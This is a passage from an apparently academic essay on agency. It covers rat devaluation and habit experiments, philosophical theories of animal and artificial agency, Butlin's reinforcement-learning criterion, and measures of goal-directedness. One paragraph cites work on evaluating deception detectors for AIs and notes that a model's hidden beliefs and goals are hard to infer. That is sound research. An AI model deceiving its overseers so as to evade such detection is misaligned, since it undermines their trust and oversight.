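The devaluation test also involves a kind of knowledge, since a rat that no longer wants the pellets will press less for that reason only if it connects the lever with them. But it may connect them only because pressing and pellets have often occurred together, so that one reminds it of the other. The contingency test is still useful because it can show whether the rat is sensitive to the effect of pressing. When an experimenter adds free pellets, pressing and pellets still occur together, but pressing no longer affects whether pellets come. A rat that then presses less has responded to the loss of that effect.

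Alcaraz, Fresno and colleagues (2018), in *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, gave both tests to the same rats. They altered neurons so that a drug would silence the connections from part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to the thalamus, deep inside it. Before the devaluation test, each rat ate its fill of one of the two foods it had learned to earn. Eight rats given salt water instead of the drug then preferred the action that had earned the other food, while six rats given the drug chose both actions about equally. When offered both foods directly, however, the drugged rats preferred the one they had not just eaten. The food they had eaten had therefore lost value for them, but this did not affect which action they chose.

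The drugged rats still passed the contingency test. After the researchers made one food free, the rats favoured the action that was still needed to get its food. This counts against the idea that rats pass the test only because they tire of the free food, since the drugged rats had been unable to use such a change in value to guide their choices.

In another set of rats, Alcaraz and colleagues silenced the opposite connections, from the thalamus to the cortex. While food was still arriving, these rats performed the degraded action less, just as undrugged rats did. In the test without food, they no longer distinguished between the two actions. They could adjust to results they were experiencing but could not use what they had learned about them earlier. Testing them only with food present would have missed this deficit. The drug also seemed to weaken their response to devaluation, but this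 was not clear with seven rats in each group.

### Learning what an outcome is worth

Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that hunger does not always make a rat work harder for a food it knows how to get. Psychologists had originally assumed that a change in an animal's needs would immediately change the value of whatever met them. Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food that was new to them. He then deprived them of food and tested them with no food coming from the lever. They pressed no more than rats that were not hungry. Other rats that had eaten the new food while hungry, away from the lever, pressed more.

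The same thing happens when hunger is reduced. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then made them less hungry and tested them without food. The change had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets when they were less hungry. In *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine concluded that an animal must learn the value of an outcome in a given state of need by encountering it in that state, a process they call *incentive learning*.

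Very young rats apparently have to learn that food is what they need. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe experiments in which food-deprived rat pups did not look for food unless they had previously eaten while deprived. The same was true of thirsty pups and water.

Incentive learning can also matter when the experimenter uses illness to devalue an outcome. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, compare two explanations of how becoming ill after drinking sucrose affects a rat. The rat may learn that sucrose signals illness, in which case one illness should be enough to reduce its lever pressing. Alternatively, the illness may change how sucrose will taste, which the rat discovers only when it tastes sucrose again.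 In several experiments by Balleine, Dickinson and others, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose and then became ill once. They later pressed less only if they had tasted sucrose again before the test.

Robert Rescorla obtained a different result in the early 1990s. His rats earned food pellets with one action and a sucrose solution with another, and became ill once after consuming one of the two. They did not taste that food again, yet in the test they performed less of the action that had earned it.

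Balleine and colleagues attributed the difference to how close each action was to the food. In their experiments, a rat pressed a lever and then had to push open a panel to reach the food, whereas Rescorla's rats had no panel. To test this explanation, they trained 16 thirsty rats to obtain sucrose by performing two actions in a fixed order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. They injected half of the rats with lithium chloride immediately after the session and the other half six hours later, too late for the rats to connect the sucrose with the illness. In the test without sucrose, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first just as often. When the researchers brought the sucrose back, these rats soon cut down on both. In a second experiment, tasting sucrose again after the illness reduced the first action but had no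 effect on the second.

Balleine and colleagues think that a separate kind of learning influences the action nearest the food. In *Pavlovian* learning, an animal learns that one thing signals another, regardless of what the animal does, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell signalled food. Signals of food make an animal more inclined to act, and they can lose this effect as soon as the food becomes associated with illness. On this account, only the action further from the food depends on the value that the rat has learned from experience. If they are right, researchers have to interpret devaluation results with care. A rat that goes on pressing may know what the lever does but not yet have found out that it dislikes the food. A rat that stops the action closest to the food may have stopped because the surrounding signals no longer attract it, rather than because it considered what the action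 would bring.

### How an action becomes a habit

Adams reported in 1982 that the amount of training can determine whether a rat passes the devaluation test. Rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses before he devalued the food pressed less in the test without food, as in the experiments of 1981. Rats that had made 500 showed no such reduction. Overtrained rats keep pressing even if they have tasted the food since it was devalued, so, unlike the rats in Balleine's experiments, they are not ignorant of its new value. The usual explanation is that the rat first learns what pressing leads to, and that with practice a direct link between the situation and the response takes over. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, add that for this to happen, conditions must stay constant while the animal repeats the action.

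In 1985 Dickinson proposed that a rat's lever pressing becomes a habit because the rat no longer experiences the connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, not because of repetition itself. A rat that is new to the lever presses irregularly. It gets more pellets when it presses often and fewer when it pauses, so it keeps experiencing that connection. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate and rarely finds out what would happen if it stopped.

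This explanation predicts that habits can form quickly if the connection between pressing and food is weak from the start. If a lever delivers a pellet on every tenth press, a rat that doubles its rate of pressing doubles its food. If a pellet instead becomes available once a minute and the next press releases it, a rat that presses 60 times a minute gets hardly more food than one that presses 10 times. Dickinson reported that even limited training with such a weak connection favoured habits. The same lever press can therefore be a goal-directed action or a habit, depending on how the animal learned it.

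A 2011 experiment with young children by Klossek and colleagues supports this explanation. The children learned two actions, each of which played a different video clip. Some always had both actions available, and others had only one at a time, but both groups performed each action equally often. The researchers then showed one clip until the children were tired of it. The children who had trained with a choice preferred the action that played the other clip, while those who had trained on one action at a time chose both equally. When children choose between two actions, they regularly see that the clip for the action they didn't take does not play.

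Adams's overtraining result has been much harder to reproduce in adult humans. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for three days to press buttons for snacks kept pressing for a snack they had eaten their fill of, while people who had trained for one day did not. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce habits by extended training. Two used tasks where participants acted to avoid something unpleasant, one used a task with rewards, and two were independent attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment. Extra training did not make people less sensitive to the value of the outcome in any of the five.

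These failures mean that nobody can infer from the amount of practice alone that an action has become a habit. They do not show that people have no habits. A few days in a laboratory are short compared with the years in which someone learns to reach for a light switch, and people who know they are in an experiment may think about each response and override a habit.

### What a rat shows by passing

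A rat that passes a devaluation test conducted without food has stored something about the action's outcome. It cannot be relying only on a link between the lever and pressing, because that link did not change when the food became unpleasant. If the rat also acts less once the outcome arrives even when it does not act, it is sensitive to whether the action makes a difference. These conclusions apply to a particular action after a particular course of training, so a rat that fails when pressing an overtrained lever may pass when pulling a chain, an action it learned last week. Most of the results are also averages over small groups, and an average can hide an animal that solved the problem differently, as Hershberger's sidestepping chick illustrates.

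Passing a test of goal-directed action does not show how the rat combines what it knows. De Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* that associations can account for the behaviour that belief-desire psychology describes. In one version, thinking of the pellet reminds the rat of the action that has produced it before. In another, the rat first thinks of pressing the lever, which brings the pellet to mind, and then presses or not depending on the pellet's value. Neither version requires the rat to draw a conclusion from premises. Philosophers disagree about whether the knowledge involved counts as belief.

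Liljeholm matches the reward in psychological theories to a desire, and the contingency to a belief about how to get what one wants, but she denies that this fully explains agency. Suppose that in one pair of levers, one usually brings food and the other usually brings water, while in a second pair, each lever brings food half the time and water half the time. To an animal that is as hungry as it is thirsty, all four levers are worth the same. But if the animal becomes thirstier, it can switch levers to get water only with the first pair. Liljeholm calls the difference between what the available actions bring about *instrumental divergence*, and she argues that an animal needs it for real control over what happens. The current value of each action does not show whether the animal has this control.

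Balleine's hungry rats also differed from people in a way that passing the test can hide. The rats had learned that the lever brought food, but hunger did not make them press more until they had eaten that food while hungry. A person who had eaten a certain biscuit only after large meals would expect it to be welcome when she was hungry, because she knows that food relieves hunger. People can also learn that an outcome has lost its value without experiencing it. Griffiths and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers learned this from a red cross on a screen, and activity fell in a part of the brain that tracks value, much as it does after someone has eaten enough of a food.

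## The case for explaining learned agents as animals are explained

The animal account appeals to people who study machines because it might let them say what a system is acting for before philosophers agree about its beliefs. The case for it usually begins with the objection that the belief-desire account takes the most demanding kind of action as its model and leaves simpler agents unexplained.

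### Spiders, cows and paramecia

Animals hunt, build dams and store food for the winter, so it seems obvious that they act. But on the causal theory that Davidson made standard, an action is a bodily movement with the right mental causes, so we cannot say whether a dog acts without knowing what goes on in its mind. *Animal Agency* (Steward, 2022) explains why this is difficult to find out. A dog that has chased a cat up a tree may not distinguish cats from squirrels, or trees from bushes, so it is unclear whether it believes that a *cat* is up a *tree*. A bird building its first nest chooses moss and grass with care, but it may have no idea that eggs are coming, so we may doubt that it intends to make a place for them.

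Steward would sooner question the causal theory than accept that animals don't act. "Human agency is, first and foremost, a species of animal agency", she writes, and she thinks philosophers who ignore this also misunderstand the human case. For example, someone who absent-mindedly scratches an itch or fiddles with her ring is moving her own hand, although she does not intend to and may not want to.

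Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known example in 1978. A spider moves its legs as it crosses the floor. If a child ties strings to the legs and pulls them, they may move exactly the same way, but now the child is moving them. We can tell these cases apart without knowing whether spiders believe or intend anything, and the difference seems to be the same as between raising your arm and having someone else lift it.

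Tyler Burge argued in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009) that even a paramecium, a single-celled organism, is a primitive agent when it swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. Although it perceives nothing, its swimming is coordinated behavior by the whole organism and serves its needs. Pacherie's point about human action as a paradigm applies here too, since a theory of how reasons cause actions cannot explain how a swimming paramecium differs from a drifting grain of sand.

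None of this yet supports counting machines as agents. Steward doubts that the paramecium is an agent, because its direction seems to depend on a few conditions such as the temperature and acidity of the water. If those conditions fix all its movements, it settles nothing itself and belongs with robots and self-driving cars. A cow wandering across a field, by contrast, seems to make movements that need not have happened at just that time or in just that way. Steward develops this contrast into the view that an agent must itself settle some of what happens, and that what it settles can be neither determined in advance nor a matter of chance. The output of a trained network depends on its weights, its input and sometimes a random draw, so on this view it is hard to see how the network could be an agent. Burge's standards for success come from the needs of living things, and a network has no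 such needs.

We can therefore accept that agency requires no beliefs or desires and still deny that any machine has agency. Wong (2025) complains that writers on artificial agents have assumed that such systems can act and have not asked how that is possible. To answer this complaint, supporters of the animal account need a theory of simple agency that does not depend on biology or on freedom from causes.

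### Dretske's bird

Fred Dretske, who developed his theory between the 1980s and the 1990s, held that an action is behaviour that thought governs. He had a modest idea of what thought requires. As Butlin sets the theory out, a system's behaviour is an action if three conditions hold:

1. The system has an internal state that is correlated with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
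3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

A bird can learn to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. As it explores, the bird pecks at various things, and the red pellets taste good, so a connection forms between that visual state and pecking. The connection forms because the state occurs when red pellets are present. If the state had occurred with red pebbles instead, pecking would have brought no food and the bird would not have learned to peck in response to it. Once the connection has formed, the bird performs the action of eating red pellets.

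The third condition ensures that what the state indicates affects what the bird does. A thought could cause a movement without its content mattering, just as a soprano's high note can shatter a glass whatever the word she is singing means. In the bird, the link between the state and red pellets helps explain why the state now causes pecking. Dretske was therefore willing to say that the bird "believes" there are red pellets in front of it. The bird can have this belief without language and without being able to combine it with other beliefs in an argument.

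Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks five years earlier. Engineers now routinely build systems that learn, so we can ask which of them meet Dretske's conditions.

### A classifier that meets the conditions

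Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. During training, a pattern of activity in the image classifier AlexNet comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. The pattern causes the network to assign a high probability to "panda", and training preserves the weights that make it do so because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet sorting pictures seems to be its function rather than a goal it pursues.

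Dretske could reply that AlexNet does act, in a very small way. Butlin's answer is that AlexNet differs from clearer cases of agency in what it can learn from. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Even if it did, training compares each label only with the correct label for the same picture, so the network could not learn to give a label in order to bring about a later result.

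Butlin therefore replaces Dretske's conditions with a stricter criterion. To be an agent, a system must respond differently to different inputs at least partly because it has learned to, and the process that shaped its responses must be sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive in this way if it is influenced by information about how outputs change later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

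The bird may not meet this standard if it learns only that pecking at red things brings an immediate good taste, because it has not learned to use one action to make another possible. It would clearly meet the standard if it also learned to hop onto a branch from which it could reach the pellets.

### How credit reaches an earlier action

Researchers call the error from which DQN, the Atari player, learns the temporal difference error:

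R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The middle term includes the value of the situation the action led to, so an action can gain credit for a reward that a later action obtains.

In another game, the player starts at a closed gate. The player can leave, which scores nothing and ends the game, or open the gate, which loses 1 point. Pressing a switch behind the gate gives 10 points and ends the game. The estimates start at zero and change as they did in the game with two doors, by half of the error each time and with γ at 0.9. The system also has to try the action with the lower estimate occasionally, or it may never correct that estimate if it is wrong.

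| Trip through the gate | Error for opening the gate | New estimate for the gate | New estimate for the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −1 | −0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 + 0.9 × 5 − (−0.5) = 4 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −1 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 1.5 = 4.25 | 3.625 | 8.75 |

After one trip, the estimate for opening the gate is lower than the estimate for leaving, because the system has recorded the penalty at the gate but has not yet included any of the later reward from the switch. After the second trip, the gate has the higher estimate. With more trips, its estimate approaches 8, which is −1 plus 0.9 times 10. A learner that counted only immediate rewards would lower its estimate for the gate to −0.5, then −0.75, and eventually almost to −1, so it would leave nearly every time.

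The trained system opens the gate because doing so has led to the switch. Butlin argues that this is enough for the system to have a goal, since we can explain the whole system's outputs by what they contribute to reward over the episode. He also thinks such a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does.

The criterion sorts other systems in ways that are not always obvious:

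| System | An agent, on Butlin's view? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a programmed route through a maze | No | Its moves help it through the maze, but it did not learn them |
| Planner that searches a model supplied by its programmer | No | It looks ahead but does not learn |
| Learner that chooses among slot machines | Generally no | It learns which machine pays best, but its choices do not change its situation |
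| Monte Carlo learner | Yes | It favours actions that more total reward has followed, on average |
| DQN | Yes | It passes credit back to earlier actions |
| R-Max | Yes | It learns a model of its environment and looks ahead with it |
| Network trained to copy DQN's moves | No | Its training compares single moves and takes no account of their results |

The hardest conclusion to accept is that the copy is not an agent. It could make the same move as DQN in every position, so someone watching only the screen could not tell the two apart. Butlin replies that agency depends on where behaviour comes from. Instrumental value explains why DQN opens the gate, but it explains the copy's behaviour only indirectly, through the examples that engineers gave it. He likewise accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

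This difference between the programs is real, but it doesn't help anyone predict what they will do in the original game. The criterion concerns why a system has its dispositions. Someone who has to work beside the system may care more about how it would respond if the switch stopped producing rewards.

### Looking ahead as acting for reasons

R-Max, by contrast, has tables which record that opening the gate leads to the switch and that pressing the switch brings 10 points. Before it moves, it calculates that opening the gate and pressing the switch would bring 9 points in total, while leaving would bring none. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which search ahead with a model in this way are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons.

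The 10 points are a good candidate for R-Max's reason for opening the gate, because it predicts them and uses that prediction to select the move. DQN has only a number attached to the gate. The animal account lets us describe what R-Max does without deciding whether it has beliefs. A supporter of the belief-desire account could say that R-Max's record of where the gate leads works as a belief and its record of the points as a desire, but R-Max cannot state its reason and uses the records only in one fixed calculation.

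*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes something like this ability a requirement for being an agent at all. It defines the essential property of agents, natural or artificial, as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions, representing what would follow from each action they might take. R-Max appears to meet this requirement and DQN does not. Butlin objects that accounts based only on what happens just before an output have trouble distinguishing DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning at that moment. A supporter of the stricter definition could answer that neither system is an agent, but would still need a way to distinguish learning to give up a point at a gate for the sake of a switch from learning to label pandas.

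The dispute matters because DQN differs from R-Max much as a habitual rat differs from a goal-directed one. Butlin says that his account of goals does not describe what distinguishes goal-directed from habitual action in animals. DQN can therefore have a goal in his sense even if every move it makes is a habit. People who say that we should explain learned agents as we explain animals may mean only that a system's behaviour came from learning through consequences, which is true of both programs. They may also be making the stronger claim that the system now chooses actions for their outcomes.

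### Verdicts on language models and language agents

Butlin concluded in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents. During this training the model's outputs do not affect its inputs, so it cannot learn to use its outputs to influence its inputs. Such a model is in much the same position as the network that copies DQN. The people who wrote its training text chose many of their words for their effect on readers, but the model learned only which words tend to come next. Looking ahead to possible later words would not make the model an agent if it did so only to predict the next word better.

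Butlin thought prediction could still be a step towards agency. A model trained on many conversations might be good at predicting how a user would respond to each possible output. If it could also evaluate the resulting conversations, and used both abilities to choose its outputs, it would be selecting them for their instrumental value, as R-Max selects its moves.

He took up systems with more parts in a later paper, "The agency in language agents". The abstract on PhilPeople says it is not obvious that language agents are agents, because they select their outputs by querying language models. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on his paper and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's, he counts a system as an agent if its sensitivity to instrumental value can explain some of its outputs. The system must be able to change in response to information about goals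 so that it becomes more likely to achieve them over several steps. A single lucky change is not enough, and neither is behaviour that succeeds entirely because of what a designer knew.

A chatbot whose model has had no further training by reward is a borderline case. Its weights do not change during use, but language models can learn a task from examples or corrections in the text they are given. If a user says that a suggestion failed, the model's next suggestion may be better. Butlin's verdict depends on whether such learning is systematic enough. His 2022 verdict, which concerned how the model's weights had come about, was less generous.

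Chatbots trained by reward qualify, though perhaps only within a single response. The reward depends on the finished response, so training can favour an early word because of the later words it makes possible. But training covers one response at a time, not whole conversations, so a chatbot may have learned to begin an answer in a way that leads to a good ending without having learned to ask a question that would help it give better advice three turns later. By the same reasoning, a model rewarded for the result of a long session with tools could be sensitive to instrumental value across the whole session.

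Butlin's view also counts the generative agents of Smallville as agents, because they store memories, draw conclusions from them and have written goals. Together, these features allow them to learn systematically which actions serve their goals. For example, if the party planner recorded that three neighbours refused invitations made in the morning and two accepted invitations made in the evening, it could conclude that evenings work better and change its plan. Butlin's judgement rests on what the design makes possible. The party shows an agent behaving suitably for its goal, but evidence of learning would require its invitations to become more effective as its memories accumulated.

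The clearest case is Reflexion, another design, in which an agent evaluates each attempt at a task, writes down what it should do differently, and receives these notes when it tries again. If an agent repairing a website fails because it restarted the server before changing the settings, it might write that it should change the settings first. That note then helps explain the order of its commands on the next attempt. Its weights have not changed, but the system as a whole has learned from the results of its actions.

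Butlin does not think that these verdicts about agency settle whether a language agent desires anything, and he doubts that generative agents do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that generative agents probably have beliefs and desires, but they agree with Butlin that these systems are agents. This agreement is useful for anyone who wants to explain what such a system does without first deciding whether it has desires.

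### Degrees of agency

A borderline verdict is less puzzling if agency comes in degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper updated July 2026) describes agents by a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. An agent can represent its surroundings and its options, have goals or values, estimate the value of each option, choose among them, plan and monitor a sequence of actions, learn when results differ from what it expected, and do all this without outside control.

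A sponge larva has a low profile. It has only a precursor of a nervous system, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts when the floor is dusty also has a low profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is. Unlike dust blowing about the room, both use outside information and their own resources to accomplish something. Like Butlin, Chai and Railton exclude image classifiers, which only predict and categorise.

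A language agent that books a cinema ticket may look up film times, read reviews, consider what the user has liked before and make the purchase, all without step-by-step instructions. It plans and chooses subgoals, but the user has decided that it should buy a ticket. For now, people set most AI agents' final goals, whereas animals can form and change their own. Chai and Railton still regard language agents as agents, because they do not think that agency in general rules out goals that come from outside.

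They also explain why learning through action is so useful. Someone who acts on an expectation tests it, since the result may differ from what she expected. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its developers reported that it played better as they removed human input. It learned which moves worked by trying them, including some that no human would have suggested. Inherited or programmed responses demand less of an agent and can work well in recurring circumstances, but an agent that relies on them is less able to adapt when circumstances change.

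A profile can show what two people disagree about when they dispute whether a vacuum cleaner is an agent. They may agree about all its capacities and differ only over how much of each an agent must have. A profile cannot settle where agency begins, and Chai and Railton do not claim that it can.

### Why learning and not evolution or design

Daniel Dennett asked in 1991 why Dretske required learning, since a designer or natural selection can also connect an internal state to a useful response. An engineer can build a thermostat in which an internal state turns on the heating because it is correlated with cold, just as the bird's visual state produces pecking because of what it is correlated with.

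One simple answer is that without the requirement, thermostats and some plants would count as agents. The flowers of the scarlet gilia, one of Dretske's examples, change colour at the height of summer, so the plant presumably has some internal state that tracks the season. But nobody wants to say that thought governs the colour of its petals. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying because it gives the verdict most people want without explaining it. He suggests that autonomy may explain more. By autonomy he means a system's independence from what its designers knew or, more generally, from the information that went into its original form. An engineer had to know that heating is useful in the cold, but DQN could learn to open the gate without anyone knowing that it was worth opening. Butlin does not claim to have fully justified the requirement, but grants it to Dretske so that he can concentrate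 on other parts of the theory.

Requiring action to be learned causes trouble for the examples that opened the case. Frankfurt's spider probably inherited most of its way of walking, so it may not be the agent of its own steps, and we lose the distinction between the spider walking and a child pulling its legs. The sponge larva raises the same problem if it inherited its tendency to swim towards light. Supporters of simpler agency therefore do not share one theory. Burge counts creatures as agents even if they have learned nothing, while Dretske and Butlin include machines that have no biological needs.

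Hershberger's runway experiment gives a better reason to care about learning. Most of his chicks kept approaching their food even though this drove it away, apparently because the results of their approach could not easily correct it. If behaviour has changed in response to its results before, that is some evidence that it can do so again. But then the ability to adjust is what matters, and past learning is only evidence of it. A frozen DQN, for example, learned from the results of its actions during training but can no longer adjust to them.

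Butlin emphasises history because it can determine what counts as success. On a leading theory in the philosophy of biology, a heart's function is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of having pumped blood in the past. A heart that stops pumping is therefore malfunctioning, whatever anyone wants from it. But not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who tries to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Following Nicholas Shea, Butlin holds that learning from feedback can establish functions, as natural selection does. He adds that a whole system has goals only if the process that shapes it also uses information about how the system's outputs affect later feedback.

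This makes the line between learning and evolution hard to draw. Engineers can produce a game player by making random changes to many copies of a network, keeping the copies with the highest final scores, and repeating this for many generations. Suppose the last copy reliably opens the gate. It learned nothing during its own games, but the process favoured opening the gate because of the points that followed. If DQN has a goal because its training promoted reward over whole episodes, it seems arbitrary to deny one to this player because it was produced by selection. A defender of the line could reply that DQN's training tracked which action led to which result, while the selection process compared only final scores. But Butlin also counts Monte Carlo learners, which record how much reward followed an action and not where the action led.

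A hand-written chess program raises the opposite difficulty. It searches ahead using rules and piece values its programmer supplied, so it has learned nothing, and Butlin does not count it as an agent. Yet if the programmer lowers the value of a queen, the program may immediately choose a different move, much as a rat presses a lever less once its food pellets have become worthless. A frozen DQN has the learning history that Butlin requires, but it would go on acting as before if its rewards changed.

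## The views that reject the choice between the two accounts

Someone playing against a hand-written chess program can predict many of its moves by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules, whether or not it ever learned anything. Daniel Dennett thought that when this kind of prediction works well enough, there is no further question about whether the thing has goals. If he was right, we don't have to decide whether a learned agent is more like a deliberating adult or a lever-pressing rat. Other writers reject the choice for different reasons. Some hold that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own, some that the goals belong to the characters a model plays, and some that agency is several things at once.

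### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we predict it from its parts and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we rely on what it was made to do, as when we predict, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we work out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. An opponent can use this stance to predict a chess program's moves, which its code determines but which would take too long to work out from the code.

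Dennett argued in 1991 that beliefs and desires are "real patterns", so this view does not make goals fictions. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, explain that a pattern is real if it allows a more efficient description of something than a complete list of its details. Their example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. Some cells form a "glider", a shape that travels across the grid. Someone who has noticed the glider can predict where it will go with far less work than listing the state of every cell at every step.

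Dennett's view explains well why we confidently attribute goals to people and animals whose brains we have never examined. It has more trouble with DQN and R-Max, because attributing the goal of getting 10 points predicts their choice of door equally well, although only R-Max looks ahead. An interpretivist can answer that a good attribution must also work when circumstances change. If the switch stops yielding points and someone corrects R-Max's table of rewards, R-Max will choose another door, while a frozen DQN will not. But an interpretivist who gives this answer has to run the same experiments that researchers run on rats. She disagrees with them only about whether the results reveal hidden states or just a more detailed pattern.

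### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how useful attributing a goal is for prediction. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80% of the time.

To score the mouse, an observer starts from the hypothesis that it is trying to get cheese. She does not know how good it is at this, so she considers every rate of success. For each rate, she assumes that the mouse acts as randomly as it can while still succeeding that often. She keeps the version that best predicts what the mouse does, which here is the one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Finally, she compares it with a coin toss, by averaging the logarithm of the probability that each gives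 to the mouse's actual choices:

Trying to get cheese: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Coin toss: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum when there are two options. A mouse that always turned left would find the cheese half the time. The hypothesis that it wanted cheese would predict its turns no better than a coin toss, so the mouse would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, whether they are good or bad.

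An observer who does not know what goal a system might have can try many possible goals and keep the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this score, along with the score for the official goal, on a simulated walker that had to cross a small grid without being blown off a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as they made the walker's moves more random. When they made the task easier by enlarging the target area, the score for the official goal fell even though the walker still performed perfectly. More ways of walking now led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the walker was trying to reach the target. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the walker always headed for the nearest part of the target and so seemed to be aiming at that part.

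The score depends heavily on what the observer measures. Any program that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of producing those outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. The score also reflects only the circumstances the observer saw, so a habitual rat and a goal-directed rat that pressed a lever equally often would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behavior, and the devaluation test is one such intervention.

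### Does the mouse want cheese?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that any such score can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections use odd versions of the mouse example. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse searching for some looks the same as one wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every choice is equally good for a mouse that wants to reach the hole.

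The measure handles these cases better than it may seem to. When nothing the mouse does affects the result, the mouse scores 0, which MacDermott and colleagues interpret as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that it has none. A hungry mouse in an empty grid may well want cheese, but we can't learn this from its steps. Everitt and colleagues propose a related method that first estimates what a system can do and then measures how far it uses those abilities for a given task.

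The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. An experimenter can rule out some of these by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand, but she can always add another detail to the description, which would need another experiment to test. An interpretivist can accept that descriptions are equally good if they lead to the same predictions, and that there may be no fact about which one describes the mouse's real goal.

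It is harder to infer a language model's beliefs from its behaviour than an animal's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with a dog whose behaviour depends on whether it believes that food is unattended. We know that dogs want food, so we can infer the dog's belief from what it does. But we may be unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and different combinations of the two can explain the same output.

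Competing mice create a further difficulty for the measure. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can each smell the cheese and watch the other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. The measure treats everything apart from one agent, including the other mouse, as surroundings. Some methods drop this assumption, but they quickly require too much computation to be practical.

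Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can avoid these problems by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, since different networks can achieve the same thing in very different ways. But sorting points into two groups is closer to AlexNet's function than to a goal, so we can learn little about agents from the result. The researchers who found the board inside Othello-GPT had more success by examining the network's activity as it ran rather than its raw weights.

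Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it. This is true, but it does not make the score arbitrary. An observer chooses whether to track the cheese or the colour yellow, but her choice does not determine how well the mouse's turns follow the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as one tool among others, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to run agents in realistic simulations and watch how goal-directed behaviour develops, without first deciding what any agent wants.

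### Why bacteria have goals and language models do not

The enactive view starts from the organism and asks why anything matters to it. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply it to language models, using the definition of agency that Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009. They accept that someone who thinks of the mind as a processor of information can comfortably call a language model an agent. A model can infer from a forecast of rain that you should take an umbrella, and on that approach it hardly matters that it has never been wet. They think that the approach overlooks the difference between an action and any other output, and they set three conditions for agency:

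- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** Things are good or bad for the system because of what it needs in order to continue.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings and regulates them according to those needs.

Bacteria meet all three conditions. For example, sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it because it has to keep its metabolism going. The third condition is needed because a movement can serve someone's needs without being his action, as when a nurse turns a hospital patient over in bed.

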